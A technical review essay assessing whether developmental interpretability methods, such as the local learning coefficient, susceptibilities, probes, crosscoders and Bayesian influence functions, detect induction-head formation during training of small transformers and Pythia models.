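A match between a boundary and a known event is weaker evidence if someone adjusted the boundary knowing about the event. Hoogland and colleagues say they found the boundaries first and then searched for changes that coincided with them. They also point out that the boundaries follow automatically once the smoothing and tolerance are set. But they do not say, in either version of their work, that they chose these settings before they knew when the induction heads formed, and they knew from the start that such a model would form induction heads.

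The risk differs between the stages. For the first two, they looked for measurements that changed inside a window they already had. A model changes in many ways early in training, so such a search has a good chance of finding something. For stages 3 and 4, the measurements came from earlier work, which left much less freedom, though they could still have moved the boundaries to fit. Changing the tolerance could not have moved the peak at 6,500 or the trough at 8,500, but different smoothing could have shifted them somewhat or, if strong enough, erased the short dip between them.

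Their sampler settings raise less concern, because they chose the step size and localization by criteria that don't involve induction heads. They checked that the chains settled, did not diverge and did not escape to lower losses. But the procedure still involves a fair amount of judgement, such as the decision not to divide stage 5, and the probability of a chance match depends on how many boundaries the procedure could have drawn.

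### Measuring one head at a time

An LLC for the whole model can show when the model changed, but not which heads changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) adapts the coefficient to single heads by letting the sampler change only one head's parameters. Halving the allowed rise in loss shrinks the volume of acceptable settings for that head by some factor, and the refined LLC is the base-2 logarithm of that factor. For a head with a value of 10, each halving shrinks the volume by a factor of about 1,000. The value can be read as the number of extra bits needed to describe the head's parameters after each halving.

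Wang and colleagues applied this to the same two-layer model. Classified by behaviour, its 16 heads include two previous-token heads, one head that attends to the current token and two induction heads. They call the rest multigram heads, because removing them mostly harms the prediction of common token sequences. All the heads had similar curves early in training, and the curves then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm, applied to the curves without the labels, produced groups that matched the types.

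On this model, the refined LLC passes a harder test than the ordinary LLC does, since it separates the right heads. But with 16 heads and only a few types, a good match is easier to get than it would be in a large model, and the multigram group includes at least two heads that mainly match brackets. The algorithm also groups heads but doesn't identify what they do, so someone who did not know about induction heads would learn only that two second-layer heads developed alike.

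Second-layer heads with low final values tend to carry out simple procedures, such as induction or bracket matching, while those with high values have memorised more token sequences. This may help explain why the whole-model signal in stage 4 was modest, although Wang and colleagues do not draw that connection, and the values for separate heads need not add up to the model's value.

Wang and colleagues also measured the coefficient on different kinds of text. At the end of training, the two induction heads had almost the same value on the ordinary training mix, but one had a clearly higher value on computer code. They predicted from this that this head specialised in patterns common in code, and then looked at the passages where removing each head did the most harm. The passages for the head with the higher value contained more punctuation and special characters. Because the prediction came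 before the check, this is one of the better tests in this line of work, although the check relies on a selection of examples. The refined curves also indicated that in-context learning developed at different times in the two heads.

For stage 3, Wang and colleagues measured the coefficients on text generated by a one-layer model, which contains only the simpler patterns that such a model can learn. The coefficients of the first-layer multigram heads began to fall during this stage, while those of the second-layer heads rose. The researchers interpreted this as the model reorganising what it had learned about simple sequences to make room for computation that uses both layers. This could partly explain why the whole-model LLC fell, but they did not test that.

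Refined estimates have the same problems as ordinary ones, and one of those problems is worse. A head in the middle of training is probably not at a local minimum of the loss on the training data. It is even less likely to be at a local minimum of the loss on code alone, because training balances code against all the other data and can leave the loss on code higher than it could be. Wang and colleagues claim only that the ordering of the heads is probably right, not that the values are accurate. Hitchcock and Hoogland later found that the standard sampler gave inconsistent curves for single heads in a four-layer model, which weakens even that claim for larger networks.

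### Linking heads to tokens

Susceptibilities connect individual heads to individual predictions. A head's susceptibility for a token in context measures whether changes to the head that raise the model's overall loss also raise the loss on that token by more than average. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) defines it as minus the covariance between the change in overall loss and the change in the token's loss relative to the average, taken over parameter settings near the checkpoint.

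As a simplified example, suppose three random changes to a head raise the overall loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2 nats, and raise the loss on one token by 0, 0.3 and 0.6 nats more than average. The covariance is 0.02, so the susceptibility is −0.02. A negative value means that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive value means that the head hinders the prediction.

Each token in context then has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and the researchers plotted many tokens in two dimensions at four points in training. As the induction circuit formed, tokens that complete a repeated pair, such as the second "seven" in "lamp, seven, river, lamp, seven", visibly separated from the others. Three more training runs gave similar plots. Earlier work from the same group had also used susceptibilities to distinguish the induction circuit's heads from other heads in four runs.

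These pictures add little to the dating of the event. The four checkpoints (steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900) sit close to the stage boundaries already found with the LLC, so the pictures can't confirm those boundaries independently. The researchers also chose which tokens to colour as induction tokens, using a definition they had written beforehand. Most of the variation is unrelated to induction. A single direction, along which all heads help or hinder a token together, accounts for 98.8% of the variance at step 900 and 95.2% at the end, so differences between kinds of token must appear mostly in the remaining few percent.

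Susceptibilities do link the circuit to the text it is used on, which neither version of the LLC does directly. Tokens made of spaces and line breaks also split off from the main body of the plot, and the researchers attribute this to a previously unnoticed mechanism that counts spaces. The method behind this new claim was checked on a known structure, the induction circuit.

### One model and one group

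The three lines of evidence come from overlapping teams centred on Timaeus, a research organisation that studies how neural networks develop. George Wang and Daniel Murfet are authors on all three and helped to develop the LLC estimator. The main results also use the same trained model. The agreement of the refined LLC and the susceptibilities with the original stages therefore shows that several related measurements are consistent for one training run, which is weaker evidence than three independent detections of the induction transition. Additional runs by the same group make it less likely that this run was unusual, but they share its architecture, data and sampling approach.

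No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment, though doing so would take little effort. The code is public, and with fewer sampling chains, Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC curve for each extra training run in about two hours on Google's TPU processors.

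## Does the coefficient work in billion-parameter models?

The model in which the LLC curve lined up with the induction transition has 3.4 million parameters, while the largest Pythia model has 12 billion. No published study appears to have estimated the LLC before and after the transition in Pythia, OLMo or any other public series, so it is unknown whether an LLC curve would show the transition in a model of that size. A researcher who found a dip or plateau elsewhere in such a curve could not cite a known success at that scale as support for it.

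Computing time does not explain the gap. Urdshals and colleagues needed about 3.5 hours on one H200 GPU for a single estimate on Pythia 6.9B, so the five checkpoints from step 256 to step 3,000 would take less than a day. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* also retrained a 14-million-parameter Pythia with dense enough checkpoints, but used them to study influence between pieces of text, not the LLC.

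### Estimates that start too late

Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. Induction heads have already formed by step 2,000, the late end of the reference range. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, the estimate rose smoothly with training, without the plateaus that Hoogland and colleagues used as stage boundaries. Function-vector heads appear during this period, at about step 16,000 according to Yin and Steinhardt, but they strengthen gradually, so the smooth curve doesn't clearly show that the LLC missed them.

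Urdshals and colleagues tested compression by rounding every parameter to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and finding the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5 nats. Plotted against the LLC, this number followed a straight line in every model, with an R² of at least 0.98 (the line accounted for at least 98% of the variation), not counting the checkpoints they excluded from the fits. This is weak evidence that one quantity measures the other, because both grow steadily during training. They note that plotting the number of values against the training step gives similar curves.

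The results were less consistent for other kinds of damage. With weight matrices replaced by products of smaller ones, the relationship mostly held but flattened out late in the training of Pythia 6.9B. Random noise proportional to each parameter also did more harm when the estimate was higher, as expected. Noise of a fixed size gave a more complicated pattern, perhaps because the parameters change in size during training.

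The estimates are in the hundreds, which suggests a problem. With *n*β set to 30, an estimate of 240 means that the sampled models' loss was 8 nats above the checkpoint's. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,304 of Pythia's possible outputs would have a loss of only 10.8 nats, so at such values the sampled models barely work.

The values are also far too low for the theory that links them to compression. The theory's leading term for the bits needed per parameter is (λ/*d*) × log₂(1/ε), where *d* is the number of parameters and ε is the allowed rise in loss. With λ = 300, *d* = 1 billion and ε = 0.5, this gives 0.0000003 bits. Urdshals and colleagues list unrealistic values among the method's open problems, along with its sensitivity to the inverse temperature and the gaps in the theory of SGLD. They therefore compare estimates only within one model at fixed settings, where they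 hypothesize that the distortions do not affect the comparison.

### A circuit identified without the LLC

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) came closer to the missing test. Ji, Wang and Sun work at the University of California, Los Angeles, and are not part of the group behind the small-model results. They measured all 144 components of Pythia 1B (128 attention heads and 16 MLPs) at all 154 public checkpoints. They asked whether the components whose removal matters most are also the ones whose parameters the data constrain most, and whether these two properties change at the same times.

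Their test case was bracket matching. In a string such as "( [ ] )", every closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opening bracket. A simple algorithm solves this with a stack, an ordered record of the open brackets, so the researchers knew which intermediate quantities to look for. They ablated each component, then restored components one at a time until the model recovered 80% of its original preference for the correct bracket. Further interventions led them to a circuit of 26 components in five stages, which encode the tokens, update the stack, read off the required bracket type, convert it into a closing bracket and shape the final prediction.

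They checked the circuit on new strings. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8% when they erased the 24 directions that encode the stack, but stayed between 58.4% and 62.6% when they erased random sets of 24 directions. They used no measurements of loss geometry to find the circuit, so any agreement between the circuit and the geometry is not built in.

Pythia 1B learns bracket matching gradually and incompletely, unlike induction, and reaches 59.5% accuracy at the end of training. Most of its errors (77%) are opening brackets, which are usually legal at that point. The study can therefore test whether geometry follows a component's importance, but not whether a method can find a sudden event, because there is none.

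### How far the sampler moves the weights

Ji and colleagues first ran ordinary SGLD and measured how far the samples were from the checkpoint. At a step size of 0.000025, the noise alone moves each weight by about √(160 × 0.000025), or 0.063, in 160 steps. A typical weight in these matrices is about 0.024, so the noise moves it by 2.6 times its size, which is too far for the samples to stay in a useful neighbourhood of the checkpoint.

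They then measured the movement directly for five components and for the whole model, at four checkpoints, with two chains each. They also tried the standard settings of the public LLC software, including a localization of 100:

| Sampler settings | Movement relative to typical weight | Chains that preserved the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Their original settings, very weak localization | 4.8 | 0 of 48 |
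| Standard, step size 0.00001 | 3.0 | 0 of 48 |
| Standard, step size 0.0001 | 6.9 | 0 of 48 |
| Localization of 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 48 of 48 |

With the original settings, the finished model's loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to 10.6 nats, about what random guessing would give. With the standard settings, the LLC estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases. The sampling chain had in effect trained the model on the small set of bracket strings, so the sampled loss was lower than the checkpoint's.

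Stronger localization doesn't solve the problem. To keep the movement to 5% of a typical weight, the localization would have to be about 700,000. That would pull the chain towards the checkpoint so strongly that the loss would have almost no influence on its path, and the samples would be random noise around the checkpoint.

Ji and colleagues also came closest to producing an LLC curve through Pythia's induction window, because they ran the original settings on the full model at every checkpoint. The curve was almost the loss curve upside down, with a correlation of 0.99 between the estimate and the negative of the loss. One would expect this if the sampled models had about the same loss at every checkpoint, as they seem to have had during the small model's induction stage. After step 2,000 the loss explains much less of the variation in Pythia's estimate, so the estimate does not depend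 on the loss alone. But this curve measures the loss on brackets, and a researcher could have drawn most of it without a sampler.

These results may not fully apply to the estimates from Urdshals and colleagues, who used a preconditioned sampler. But those estimates are in the hundreds, which suggests that their samples also strayed far.

Ji and colleagues' remedy was to define the acceptable region explicitly. They changed one component at a time in random directions and kept a parameter setting only if it met these conditions, both at closing brackets and across all positions:

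- The predicted probabilities differed from the checkpoint's by at most 0.02 nats of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
- The loss changed by at most 0.1 nats and the accuracy by at most two percentage points.
- No weight matrix moved by more than half its typical weight.

When they moved the weights by 2.5% of their typical size, every sample met the conditions in 99.96% of cases, but at 20% this fell to 52%. They also replaced the training loss with the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. This makes the checkpoint the exact minimum, so the LLC is no longer estimated at a point where the loss still slopes downwards. However, the result then measures how easily the current predictions change, not how the loss on real text would change.

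### Fisher information and the count of directions

Fisher information measures how quickly a model's predictions change as its parameters change. Moving a single parameter by a small amount δ changes the predictions by a KL divergence of about ½ × *F* × δ², where *F* is the Fisher information. Suppose the parameter is the logit that decides between two tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.5, *F* is 0.25, and moving the logit by 0.1 changes the predictions by about 0.00125 nats. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99, *F* is about 0.01, and the same move changes the predictions about 25 times less.

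With many parameters, Fisher information becomes a matrix, and its eigenvalues give the steepness along each independent direction. Ji and colleagues summarise it in two ways. The Fisher trace adds up the steepness of all directions. The count instead asks how many directions are steep enough to notice, and it is the LLC estimate that an ideal sampler would give if the loss were exactly quadratic:

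count = ½ × Σ *s*μ / (1 + *s*μ)

Here μ is the steepness of a direction and *s* is a sensitivity setting, equal to the inverse temperature times the square of the sampling radius. A direction much steeper than 1/*s* adds one half to the coefficient, and a much flatter one adds almost nothing.

If three directions have steepness 10, 0.1 and 0.001, and *s* is 100, the trace is 10.1 and the count is 1.0. Making the steepest direction ten times steeper raises the trace to 100.1 but hardly changes the count. So when a component becomes more important along directions the data already constrain, the trace will rise but the count will barely change.

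### What agreed and what did not

To measure a component's causal importance, Ji and colleagues set its output to zero and computed the KL divergence between the new predictions and the old ones. They then correlated the changes in this number from one checkpoint to the next with the changes in each geometric measure. They used partial rank correlations, which compare the order of the values after removing what the loss, the size of the weights and the training step can explain. The table gives medians over components:

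| Geometric measure | All 144 components | The 26 circuit components | Paired with the model's median ablation effect instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The Fisher trace tracks causal importance moderately well, and this held on a new set of bracket strings. But a component's trace tracks the model's median ablation effect about as well as it tracks the component's own effect, so most of the agreement comes from a trend shared by the whole model. Such a measure might help date a change that affects the whole model, but it would be poor at identifying which heads were responsible.

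The count is more specific to each component. It tracks ablation effects fairly well outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all inside it (0.09), where it matters most. Ji and colleagues attribute this to growth along directions that were already constrained, as in the three-direction example. Induction heads might behave differently while they are forming, because new structure could constrain new directions, but nobody has tested this at scale.

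The third measure does best, but it is close to being an ablation itself. It records how the predictions change when the component's output grows or shrinks slightly, and ablation shrinks the same output to zero. The near-perfect match is therefore weak evidence that parameter geometry can replace interventions.

Redundant components caused another failure. The eight heads in Pythia 1B's first layer do similar work, so removing all of them does far more damage than removing each one separately would suggest. The sum of their Fisher traces followed the sum of the separate effects (0.71) but not the effect of removing them together (0.03). Singh and colleagues found similar redundancy among induction heads in their small model, so redundancy could matter for the induction transition too.

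At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues also ran a carefully checked sampler that stayed near the trained weights. Its LLC estimates ranked the components much as ablation did, with a correlation of 0.64 on bracket strings. On brackets in natural text the correlation fell to 0.16, and among attention heads alone it was −0.18. The natural-text figure comes from only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic strings, and the researchers had not identified the circuit on natural text.

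These correlations also depend on how the parameters are scaled. Ji and colleagues normally scaled each movement to the typical weight in its matrix. When they instead moved all weights by the same absolute amount, the two correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56. Lau and colleagues proved that the true LLC does not depend on scaling, so these estimates are still far from it.

Units matter even more for a curve over training. One late-layer head helps to read the required bracket type. Its Fisher trace looks quite different depending on whether the researchers scale movements to the weights of the finished model or to those of the checkpoint they are measuring:

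| Training step | 0 | 512 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled to the finished model | 0.048 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| Scaled to the current checkpoint | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.034 | 0.050 |

Between steps 0 and 2,000, which include the induction transition, the first curve falls by more than half and the second triples. A researcher who interpreted a rise as new structure would reach opposite conclusions about the same head depending on which curve they used.

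The study's statistics also leave out the transition. Ji and colleagues set aside six checkpoints, including steps 512 and 2,000, for choosing their settings. In Pythia 1B the first induction head emerges between steps 512 and 1,000, so the statistics include no comparison of the checkpoints on either side of it. The raw measurements do cover this period, and one of them is suggestive. The ratio of the loss's fourth-order part to its quadratic part peaks between steps 128 and 512, just before induction heads appear. But both parts follow much the same course in every component, and the researchers compared them with the bracket circuit, not with induction heads, so calling the peak an early sign of induction would be a guess.

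### Does the LLC add anything to curvature?

In Pythia 1B, the LLC estimate captures almost nothing beyond curvature close to the checkpoint. Within the region that preserves predictions, the loss is so nearly quadratic that everything beyond curvature made up a median of 0.032% of the estimate, at the highest sensitivity where Ji and colleagues measured it. Their sampled estimates and the Fisher trace ranked the components almost identically, with a correlation of 0.997. The sampler needed 3,072 loss evaluations per component, while the trace needed 32 products of the curvature matrix with a random vector, each requiring a few gradient computations.

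The count didn't settle on a value either. Raising the sensitivity *s* tenfold roughly quadrupled it, and it kept growing as far as the researchers could measure. Pythia 1B has directions of every degree of steepness, with no gap between the constrained and the free. The LLC is supposed to be the limit of the count as *s* increases, but the measurements don't show what that limit would be.

A better way of processing the samples would not change this. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, addresses a different weakness. The usual estimator subtracts the checkpoint's loss even when the checkpoint is not at a minimum. Cai builds on a method Imai proposed in 2019, which uses the variance of the sampled losses instead of their average. In the ideal case this variance is λ/(*n*β)², so multiplying it by (*n*β)² gives λ without subtracting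 a baseline loss.

With small batches, however, the measured loss also varies because the batches differ. Cai evaluates each sampled setting on several batches, estimates this noise from the spread between them, and subtracts it. In small networks that classify handwritten digits, the noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at one point in training. In all five training runs, the corrected variance dipped in mid-training and then rose, while the uncorrected variance kept falling. No event in these networks is as well understood as the induction transition, so it is hard to tell whether the dip reflects a real change.

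Cai's estimator is still sensitive to a sloping loss. In the earlier one-parameter example, the slope that lowered the usual estimate by 4.7 would raise Cai's variance-based estimate by the same amount. Cai also states that the correction does not fix errors in the sampling itself. If the sampler has moved every weight by several times its size, the method still measures the wrong region, though more cleanly.

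Defenders of the LLC have a serious theoretical reply. Urdshals and colleagues argue that degeneracy, the freedom to move parameters without changing the loss, matters more than curvature for how much information a model's parameters contain. If one quadratic direction becomes 100 times steeper, specifying its parameter takes about 3.3 more bits, whatever the allowed rise in loss. If a quadratic direction becomes entirely free, the number of bits saved grows by half a bit every time the allowed rise is halved. When the allowed rise is small enough, free directions therefore matter more than differences in steepness. Exact calculations by Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues also support the idea that the coefficient captures something a parameter count would miss, since in some two-parameter networks it falls as layers are added.

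However, this argument concerns very small allowances, and the large-scale estimates use much larger ones. Urdshals and colleagues allowed a rise of 0.5 nats in their compression test, and at that level a fixed difference of a few bits can easily outweigh the savings from free directions. They also compared compressibility with the LLC and with the training step, but not with a curvature measure, so their results cannot show whether the LLC or curvature predicts compressibility better.

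Another reply is that a sampler that moves far from the checkpoint may still measure something useful. Urdshals and colleagues cite a proof that the inverse temperature acts like a resolution setting, so a rough estimate could describe the loss landscape at a coarser scale. This view fits the results from the small regression model, where curvature missed most of the stage boundaries that the LLC found.

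Ji and colleagues found some evidence that the coefficient works in Pythia 1B. Their far-ranging SGLD estimates tracked the growth of one internal quantity, the distance back to the last unclosed bracket, as measured by a linear probe on the model's vectors. The partial correlation was 0.46, much higher than for any of the local measures. But when they compared changes between neighbouring checkpoints, the correlation fell to 0.02. The estimates followed the slow trend but missed the timing, which a developmental method has to get right.

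## Do probes, feature tracking and data attribution find the event?

Several other developmental methods, which examine a model's internal vectors, output weights or training data, have been applied to the early training of Pythia models. Most showed a signal at the induction transition only after researchers supplied a repeated pattern, a set of heads or a time window. One showed a change at about the time of the transition without such help, but in a different part of the model, and the match in timing may be a coincidence.

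### Probing

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's internal vectors. For example, the phrase "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are" because its subject is plural. To find out when a model begins to track whether a subject is singular or plural, researchers collect the model's vector at the last word of many such phrases and label each phrase singular or plural. They then fit a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the vector's entries with a threshold. They repeat this at every checkpoint and plot the classifier's accuracy on phrases not used to fit it.

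A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. The probe's weights are learned from the researchers' labels, and later layers may not read the same direction. In the Hapax model, for example, most of the top prefix-matching heads worked against predicting the token they attended to, yet a probe on their output might well decode that token.

Researchers also dispute whether a probe extracts information or learns the task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, replaced the trained classifier with a prompting method, which learned much less of the task on its own. They then tested directly whether the model uses a property by removing the attention heads essential to it and measuring how well the model still predicted ordinary text, much as ablation does for induction heads.

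A natural probe for the induction transition would try to decode "seven" at the second "lamp" in "lamp, seven, river, cloud, lamp". Untrained attention heads spread their attention over the whole context, so a trace of "seven" reaches this position even before training, mixed with every other token. In a sequence of 50 random tokens, a probe that could tell only which tokens had appeared would be right about once in 50, compared with once in 50,304 for a random guess among Pythia's possible outputs. The probe's accuracy would therefore mean little without a baseline from the untrained model. No published study appears to have run this test on early checkpoints.

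Earlier work applied probes to grammar and word meaning instead. *Pretrained Language Model Embryology* (2020) followed ALBERT, a model that reads text in both directions, and found that accuracy on four tasks changed in similar ways during training, so these curves don't help much in telling one event from another. On one task, identifying who did what to whom, accuracy peaked at about 150,000 steps and then fell slightly. *Subspace Chronicles* (2023) argues that accuracy alone makes it hard to interpret how a representation changes, so it compares the subspaces that carry the information.

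The choice of control can reverse a trend. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) used probes on checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B to identify the dictionary form of words. In OLMo 2, the probes were more accurate early in training than at the end. But their selectivity, which is their accuracy minus the accuracy on a control task that a probe can solve only by memorising, rose throughout.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful probing study for early checkpoints. They fitted probes for subject number at 32 public checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B, and kept each noun out of the test data if it appeared in the training data, so that a probe couldn't succeed by memorising nouns such as "keys". By step 512 the probe was almost perfect, while the model's own preference between "are" and "is" was still at chance. Probes trained on the prompt's tokens alone, or on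 random numbers, stayed near chance.

The delay comes from the model's output matrix, which has one row per token and turns the final vector into logits. Suppose the final vector at "cabinet" is (0.1, 2.0), and its second entry encodes a plural subject. The model's preference for "are" over "is" is the dot product of this vector with the row for "are" minus the row for "is". If that difference is (−1, 0.02) early in training, the result is −0.06 and the model prefers "is". If it later becomes (−1, 0.5), the same vector gives 0.9 and the model prefers "are".

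He and colleagues tested this on Pythia 1B by combining vectors from step 1,000 with the finished model's output matrix. Accuracy on the agreement phrases rose from 80% to 92.5%, but it fell to 57% when they first rotated the final matrix to match the early one as closely as possible. The probe results are therefore firmer evidence of the delay.

A date read from a model's outputs can therefore be later than the change inside the model. The prefix-matching score avoids this problem because it measures attention directly. The copying score, the in-context learning score and accuracy on repeated sequences all pass through the output matrix. This may partly explain why accuracy on repeated sequences lagged slightly behind the prefix-matching score in Aoyama and colleagues' runs.

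Probing can't find an unknown event, because someone has to choose the labels. The probe curve for subject number neared its ceiling at step 512, just before the first induction head passed Xu's threshold in Pythia 1B, but it measures a different ability. He and colleagues ran a wider set of 20 task families, though even probes on many tasks would detect only the abilities that researchers had thought to label.

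### The spectral signal

Xu also measured how varied each attention head's output is, using the same random-pair sequences as for selectivity. Xu recorded each head's output at the repeated token in 2,000 sequences and split the outputs into independent directions. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the total squared size that lies along direction *i*, the signal is

effective number of directions = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

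Two directions with equal shares give a score of 2, and shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. A head that produces nearly the same vector for every sequence scores close to 1. An induction head copies a different random token each time, so its score should be high.

The figures for the strongest induction head in the finished Pythia 1B show the timing:

| Tokens seen | Effective directions | Selectivity for the induction target |
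|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 billion | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 billion | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.29 billion | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 20.97 billion | 35.6 | 150.7 |

The signal had risen tenfold by 0.54 billion tokens, when the head's attention to the induction target was only a fifth of its average attention to other positions. It then halved, and rose again in the interval when the head became an induction head. The first rise could be a preparatory stage or an earlier, unrelated behaviour of the same head, and these figures don't show which. If only the second rise is related to induction, the signal did not appear before the induction head did, at this checkpoint spacing.

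Xu reports that the signal rose at or before formation in all ten of the final induction heads sampled from Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, with a lead of one or two checkpoints. Three of these cases don't concern the transition itself, because one of the three Pythia heads, one of the three OLMo heads and one of the four OLMoE heads joined the circuit late. Xu's recall figures also show that at least one final head in each OLMo-family model was already above the threshold at the first public checkpoint, so any earlier rise can't be observed. The clearest evidence is therefore the other two Pythia heads.

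The larger gap is that Xu does not say how often the signal rises in heads that never become induction heads. The paper does show that the signal is not specific to induction. Attention sinks, the heads that mostly attend to the first token, had a raised signal two to four checkpoints before they formed, a longer lead than for induction heads. When Xu summed the signal over training, attention sinks and heads in the first two layers ranked above the induction heads.

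About 74 of Pythia 1B's 128 heads end up as attention sinks, and three end up as induction heads. If the signal rises before each of these 77 heads specialises, only about 4% of the rises would be in heads that end up as induction heads, and the varied heads in the first two layers would lower that share. Xu computed the signal for every head at every sampled checkpoint, so the actual share could be calculated from existing data.

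The signal did not require labels, but Xu designed the sequences and chose the position to measure with induction in mind. A researcher who did not know about induction heads could have learned that many heads had begun to produce varied outputs, but would have needed another test to find out what each one did. Xu likewise describes the method as a general indicator of specialised computation that needs a separate screen for each ability. Spectral measures of the heads' weights did no better, since none correlated with induction selectivity more strongly than 0.29.

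### Crosscoders

A sparse dictionary rewrites each of a model's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a list of thousands. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. If they fit a separate dictionary to each checkpoint, they can't reliably match features between checkpoints. A crosscoder avoids this problem by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. Each feature has one activation per token and a separate direction for each checkpoint. If a feature's direction has length 0 after one billion tokens of training and length 3 after four billion, the feature appeared in between.

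In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) applied this to public checkpoints of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the multilingual BLOOM 1B. They fitted dictionaries of 16,384 features to vectors from the middle layer, mostly for three checkpoints at a time. They then estimated how much each feature mattered to subject–verb agreement at each checkpoint, expressed as shares that add up to one across the checkpoints. In Pythia, a feature for the singular noun "woman" had shares of 0.55 at 1 billion tokens, 0.10 at 4 billion and 0.34 at 286 billion.

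Bayazit and colleagues report a significant transition in Pythia 1B between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or roughly steps 64 to 2,000. This window contains the induction transition. They plotted the model's accuracy on agreement sentences, which rose from about 50% to over 90%, and the similarity of its middle-layer vectors between checkpoints. They used these two curves to choose the checkpoints before training the crosscoders, so they did not find the transition with the crosscoders.

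The window is also too wide to count as a detection. It spans five doublings of the step number, out of about seventeen in all of Pythia's training. An event at a random point on a logarithmic time scale would fall inside it about 29% of the time, and an event early in training would do so more often. A crosscoder fitted to checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens could have shown that an induction feature appeared between the first two, which are a factor of four apart. But Bayazit and colleagues did not test for one, and their Pythia examples are features for word fragments, kinds of noun and prepositions.

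He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to the output matrix instead of to vectors from text. This method needs no labels or sample sentences, and it covers every token at each of 32 public checkpoints. They combined six measures of change between neighbouring checkpoints, such as how far each feature's direction rotated, into a score that is high only when several of them change together. To judge whether a peak could be due to chance, they shifted each measure in time by a different random amount and recomputed the score.

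In Pythia 160M, 1B and 6.9B, the score peaked between steps 512 and 1,600, a window that contains the reference date of step 1,000. Random shifts produced a peak this high 0.5% of the time for the two smaller models and 4% of the time for the largest. 20 of the 21 versions of the dictionary gave the same window. The procedure does not refer to repetition or attention, so this is the closest any method has come to finding the transition blind on public checkpoints.

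It may still be a different event from induction-head formation. At the time, the rows of the output matrix were becoming grouped by word meaning. In Pythia 160M, 33 of 35 word categories, such as nouns for animals, had their largest gain in decodability between steps 128 and 1,000. In OLMo 2 7B, the score peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000, or very roughly 36 to 110 billion tokens, which is probably long after induction heads formed. But that peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance, so it is only weak evidence that the two events are separate.

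He and colleagues also ran an experiment that could help settle the matter. They trained three 31-million-parameter models that differed only in how fast the output matrix learned. A fourfold increase in its learning rate moved the typical peak of the features from step 128 to 64, or from 64 to 32. If induction heads formed at the same step in all three runs, the two changes would be at least partly independent. He and colleagues did not measure this, but someone else may be able to do so using the checkpoints they released.

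The choice of checkpoints also affects crosscoder results. In Pythia 1B, 24% of features appeared to peak early and then decay. When He and colleagues fitted the crosscoder only on checkpoints from step 256 onward, this share fell to 0.02%. Claims about when features emerge or vanish therefore need to be tested with a different selection of checkpoints.

### Bayesian influence functions

Data attribution methods are meant to identify the training examples responsible for a model's behavior. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* uses Bayesian influence functions, which use SGLD to sample parameter settings near a checkpoint and record the loss on many tokens at each setting. The influence between two tokens is minus the covariance of their losses. If random parameter changes that hurt one prediction also tend to hurt the other, the two predictions probably rely on the same parameters.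 The susceptibilities described earlier use a similar covariance to relate a head to a token.

This method has a theoretical reason to reveal transitions without being told about them. Suppose a Bayesian learner divides its belief between a solution without induction heads and one with them, with probability π on the second. The covariance then gains a term

π × (1 − π) × (difference in the first token's loss) × (difference in the second token's loss)

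If induction lowers the two losses by 2 and 1.5 nats, this term is 0.03 when π is 1% and 0.75 when π is 50%. Influence should therefore peak in the middle of a transition, most strongly for tokens that the new solution predicts better. But the sampler stays near a single checkpoint and may never visit both solutions, so a measured peak may not come from this term.

The researchers checked the method on a small linear network that learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. The influence of one item on another sometimes changed sign, and it peaked as the network learned each distinction. Retraining without the influencing item gave a similar pattern.

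They then used the public checkpoints of Pythia 14M to measure influence between tokens that complete a repeated pair in ordinary text. This influence began to strengthen at step 128, about an eighth of the reference step, and kept growing until about step 30,000, so it doesn't date the transition. It may start early because this group of tokens includes the second "the" when "of the" appears twice, which a model can predict without an induction head once it has learned which tokens commonly follow which. The researchers also chose the sampler settings for their plots by how well influence recovered their token groups, one of which was induction, although they say that other settings gave similar results.

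For a finer view, they trained their own Pythia 14M for 20,000 steps and saved it every 100 steps. They tested it on sequences of random tokens whose second half repeats the first. Because no two sequences shared any tokens, any influence between their repeated halves had to come from a shared way of handling repetition. This influence rose sharply, peaked and levelled off, while influence involving the unrepeated halves stayed low. The induction scores of the heads involved began to rise just before the influence between repeated halves did.

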